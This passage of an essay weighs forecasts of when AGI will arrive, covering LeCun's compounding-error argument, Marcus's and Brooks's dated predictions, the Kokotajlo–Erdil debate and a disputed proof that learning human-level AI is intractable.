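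If each step has a 1% chance of error, a 500-step answer is right about 0.7% of the time (0.99<sup>500</sup>). LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that a model misunderstands one problem in ten and gets 10% of the steps in that problem wrong, but makes no errors on the other nine. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, yet it gets about 90% of the problems right.

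The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. Reasoning models often go back and redo a line that doesn't follow. If a model repairs 99 out of 100 errors before they do any harm, only 0.01% of steps contain a fatal error, and the model completes 500 steps without one 95% of the time. By the same formula, a model that writes 10,000 tokens per problem and gets 90% of problems right can make only about one fatal error in every 95,000 tokens.

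A reliable checker helps further. If each attempt has a 0.7% chance of being right, a thousand independent attempts have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one right answer, and a program such as Lean can identify it. This is why OpenAI's system could tolerate a great many wrong turns on Navier–Stokes. LeCun considers this a very wasteful way to reason, and he may be right, but his objection concerns efficiency rather than whether the method works.

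Part of his argument still holds. Toby Ord showed in 2025 that a constant chance of failure for each minute of a task fitted METR's early results quite well, so errors do add up over long tasks. But the failure rate per minute of human work halves each time the time horizon doubles. The argument is strongest for long jobs without a checker, such as running a department for six months, where a bad decision in the first week may go unnoticed until the last.

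### Marcus's predictions and bets

Marcus thinks machines lack explicit rules and facts. A program with a rule for addition can apply it to any two numbers, but a network that learned from examples may fail on numbers unlike those it has seen. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed combining neural networks with symbolic logic, stored knowledge and models of how situations develop. He also doubts that a single method can be enough. In a talk reported by R&D World, he said the mind has parts that work in different ways, and that predicting sequences is only one of the things it does.

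He has put more of his views in checkable form than most critics:

| Made | Prediction or bet | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Offered Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would manage fewer than three of five tasks by 2029 | Musk didn't accept; still open |
| April 2024 | Offered Musk $1 million that AI would not be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Musk didn't accept; Marcus would have won |
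| Before August 2025 | GPT-5 would be underwhelming | Largely right about its reception |
| December 2024 | Bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI would do fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |
| Mid-2026 | No AGI this decade | Open |

The 2024 offer was a response to Musk's forecast, reported by NDTV, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive within a year or two.

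The five tasks of 2022 were to follow a film, answer questions reliably about a novel, cook competently in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn any published mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. Shapira (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*, a livestream about AI risk, promised to "demolish" these predictions. AI has come very close on proofs, as the Lean versions of this autumn's results show. Cooking in any kitchen is still far off. Whether AI has managed the coding task depends on how strictly one reads "bug-free", a standard human programmers seldom meet in programs of that length. Marcus could still win, but with three years left his position looks much weaker than it did in 2022.

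Marcus has been more accurate about company leaders' promises than about the limits of the technology. His main claim about what is missing has also become harder to test. Current systems write code, run it and send proofs to proof-checking software, and Marcus argued in 2025 that such combinations vindicate him. If they count as the hybrid he wanted, his claim could be right and AGI could still come soon, so the claim no longer supports his date for AGI.

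### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks, the roboticist who gave Martin Ford a date of 2200, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. He has scored them every New Year's Day since and plans to continue until 2050. Many give the earliest year in which he thought something could happen. He expected a robot that could find its way around almost any American home no earlier than 2026 in a laboratory, and no earlier than 2030 as an expensive product. He expected a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog no earlier than 2048, and one that understands people as a six-year-old does only after 2050.

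He also predicted that something widely accepted as the next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He has counted large language models as fulfilling that prediction, which is generous because they are a form of deep learning and their basic design dates from 2017.

Brooks thinks what is missing is largely physical. In a 2025 essay he argued that companies can't teach humanoid robots dexterity by showing them videos of people at work, because video records nothing that the roughly 17,000 touch sensors in a human hand detect. His argument supports a late date for machines that can do every job, including plumbing and nursing. It has little bearing on desk work, which is all that many definitions of AGI cover.

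The scorecard is a good example of honest record-keeping, but a prediction that something won't happen before 2048 can look right for nearly thirty years and still turn out to be wrong.

### Learning from few examples and learning on the job

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but who will probably have a worse career than a student who does nearly as well after 100 hours. He also said that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away, which means 2030 to 2045.

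Karpathy, who told Patel a month earlier that AGI was about a decade away, or around 2035, placed more emphasis on lasting learning. A new employee asks where the invoices go, and after a few weeks remembers. A language model's weights stay fixed after release, so it has to look up the answer in its notes every time. Developers could keep training it on what happens at work, but training on new material tends to damage old skills. Karpathy also cited his years at Tesla, where each step in reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, took about as much work as the one before.

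Later results are evidence against part of this, because GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves than people to learn ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. But the games last only minutes, so they can't show whether a model would keep improving over months in the same job.

Hassabis, Sutskever and Karpathy describe much the same gap, but their dates range from 2028 to 2045, so views about what is missing explain only some of the disagreement. Those views explain much of the difference between Brooks, who wants machines to have a sense of touch, and people who would be satisfied with an AI that could do a remote worker's job. Among experts who mainly want better learning, the dates depend on how long they think the research will take.

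### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil how likely it is that AI research will speed itself up enough to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50% and Erdil put it at around 20%.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how fast AI would improve if it took over the research while computing power and real-world data stayed roughly fixed. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep finding more efficient ways to use the same resources for long enough to make, say, ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo, who expects AI to take over the research in 2027, accepts that current models need far too much data, but thinks automated researchers will fix that and most other limitations fairly quickly.

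Erdil's view has moved a long way. In 2025 he told Patel that AI would be able to do all remote work in about 2045. His colleague Tamay Besiroglu explained the reasoning behind such late dates:

1. Over about ten years, AI gained a major new ability, such as playing complex games or using language, roughly once every three years.
2. In that time, developers increased the computing power used for training by nine or ten factors of ten, or about three for each new ability.
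3. They had room for perhaps three or four more factors of ten before the cost became a sizeable share of world output.
4. Remote work might still require several new abilities, such as staying coherent over long projects and acting independently.

At the old rate, the remaining growth would yield only one more ability. The first step of this argument is the weakest, because the number of abilities depends on what counts as a major one, and a single method might supply several at once.

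Besiroglu also said he would change his mind substantially if AI could download an unfamiliar game from Steam, an online game shop, and play it to the end. Erdil thought AI was still very far from this. In November 2026 he predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to beat any game on Steam and control robots well enough to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. His median estimate for full automation is now 2040. If that includes physical work, it is a much harder milestone than remote work, so his view has shifted by more than the five years between the dates.

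These predictions are easy enough to check, once someone settles which of the many thousands of games to sample, but they won't help us choose between Kokotajlo and Erdil, because Kokotajlo expects at least as much by then. If AI fails at them, both will have been too optimistic. Whether AI beats every expert before 2029 is a better test, though still not a very strong one. If it does, someone who had trusted them equally should favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1 (his 50% against Erdil's 20%). If it doesn't, and we take Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, they should favour Erdil by only 1.6 to 1 (the 80% chance he gave of this outcome against Kokotajlo's 50%).

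### The claims that AGI exists and that learning can't produce it

Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived, as he had in the spring. According to R&D World, he meant in the spring that an AI agent might create an app that is briefly worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. His claim is compatible with even Brooks's dates, because a system can have one lucky success without being able to run a company for thirty years. Nvidia also sells chips to AI companies, so Huang gains if investors think AGI has arrived.

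At the other extreme, Iris van Rooij and five colleagues published in 2024 what they called a formal proof that creating human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that no method could do it in a practical amount of time as the problem grows. They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She has to find a program of limited size that chooses a human-like response noticeably more often than chance.

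Their proof relies on another problem, which computer scientists already had good reason to think intractable. Someone supplies strings of zeros and ones, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. In outline, the argument runs:

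1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has an efficient method for learning human-like behaviour from examples.
2. Give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as the response.
3. If the resulting program beats a coin toss on new strings, the labels are predictable. If it doesn't, they aren't.
4. Her method would therefore solve the intractable problem efficiently, so no such method can exist.

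Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, shows that the mistake is in the proof's second step. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to arbitrary strings and labels. Human behaviour is highly structured, as when people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. Structure can make a hard problem easier. Factoring large numbers seems to be hard in general, for example, but a one followed by a hundred zeros is easy to factor.

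Guerzhoy points out that the same argument would prove that no machine can learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though neural networks have sorted them well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Van Rooij and colleagues exclude examples that a computer couldn't generate efficiently, but Guerzhoy replies that this still allows far too much, including text scrambled by a cipher.

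Someone might try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, including encryption, so some human behaviour is as hard to predict as a cipher. Guerzhoy answers that the task may become easier if the examples include the written steps. If the examples leave out something essential, such as a secret key, failure to predict the result is weak evidence about intelligence. A repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" precisely and account for real networks learning some kinds of pattern much more easily than others.

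His objection is convincing, and he doesn't claim that learning from human data is tractable. It might still turn out to be intractable, but nobody has proved that. Even a sound proof of this kind would apply only to machines that learn to respond as people do. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human without seeing a human game, so a machine might learn to do people's work without learning to imitate them.
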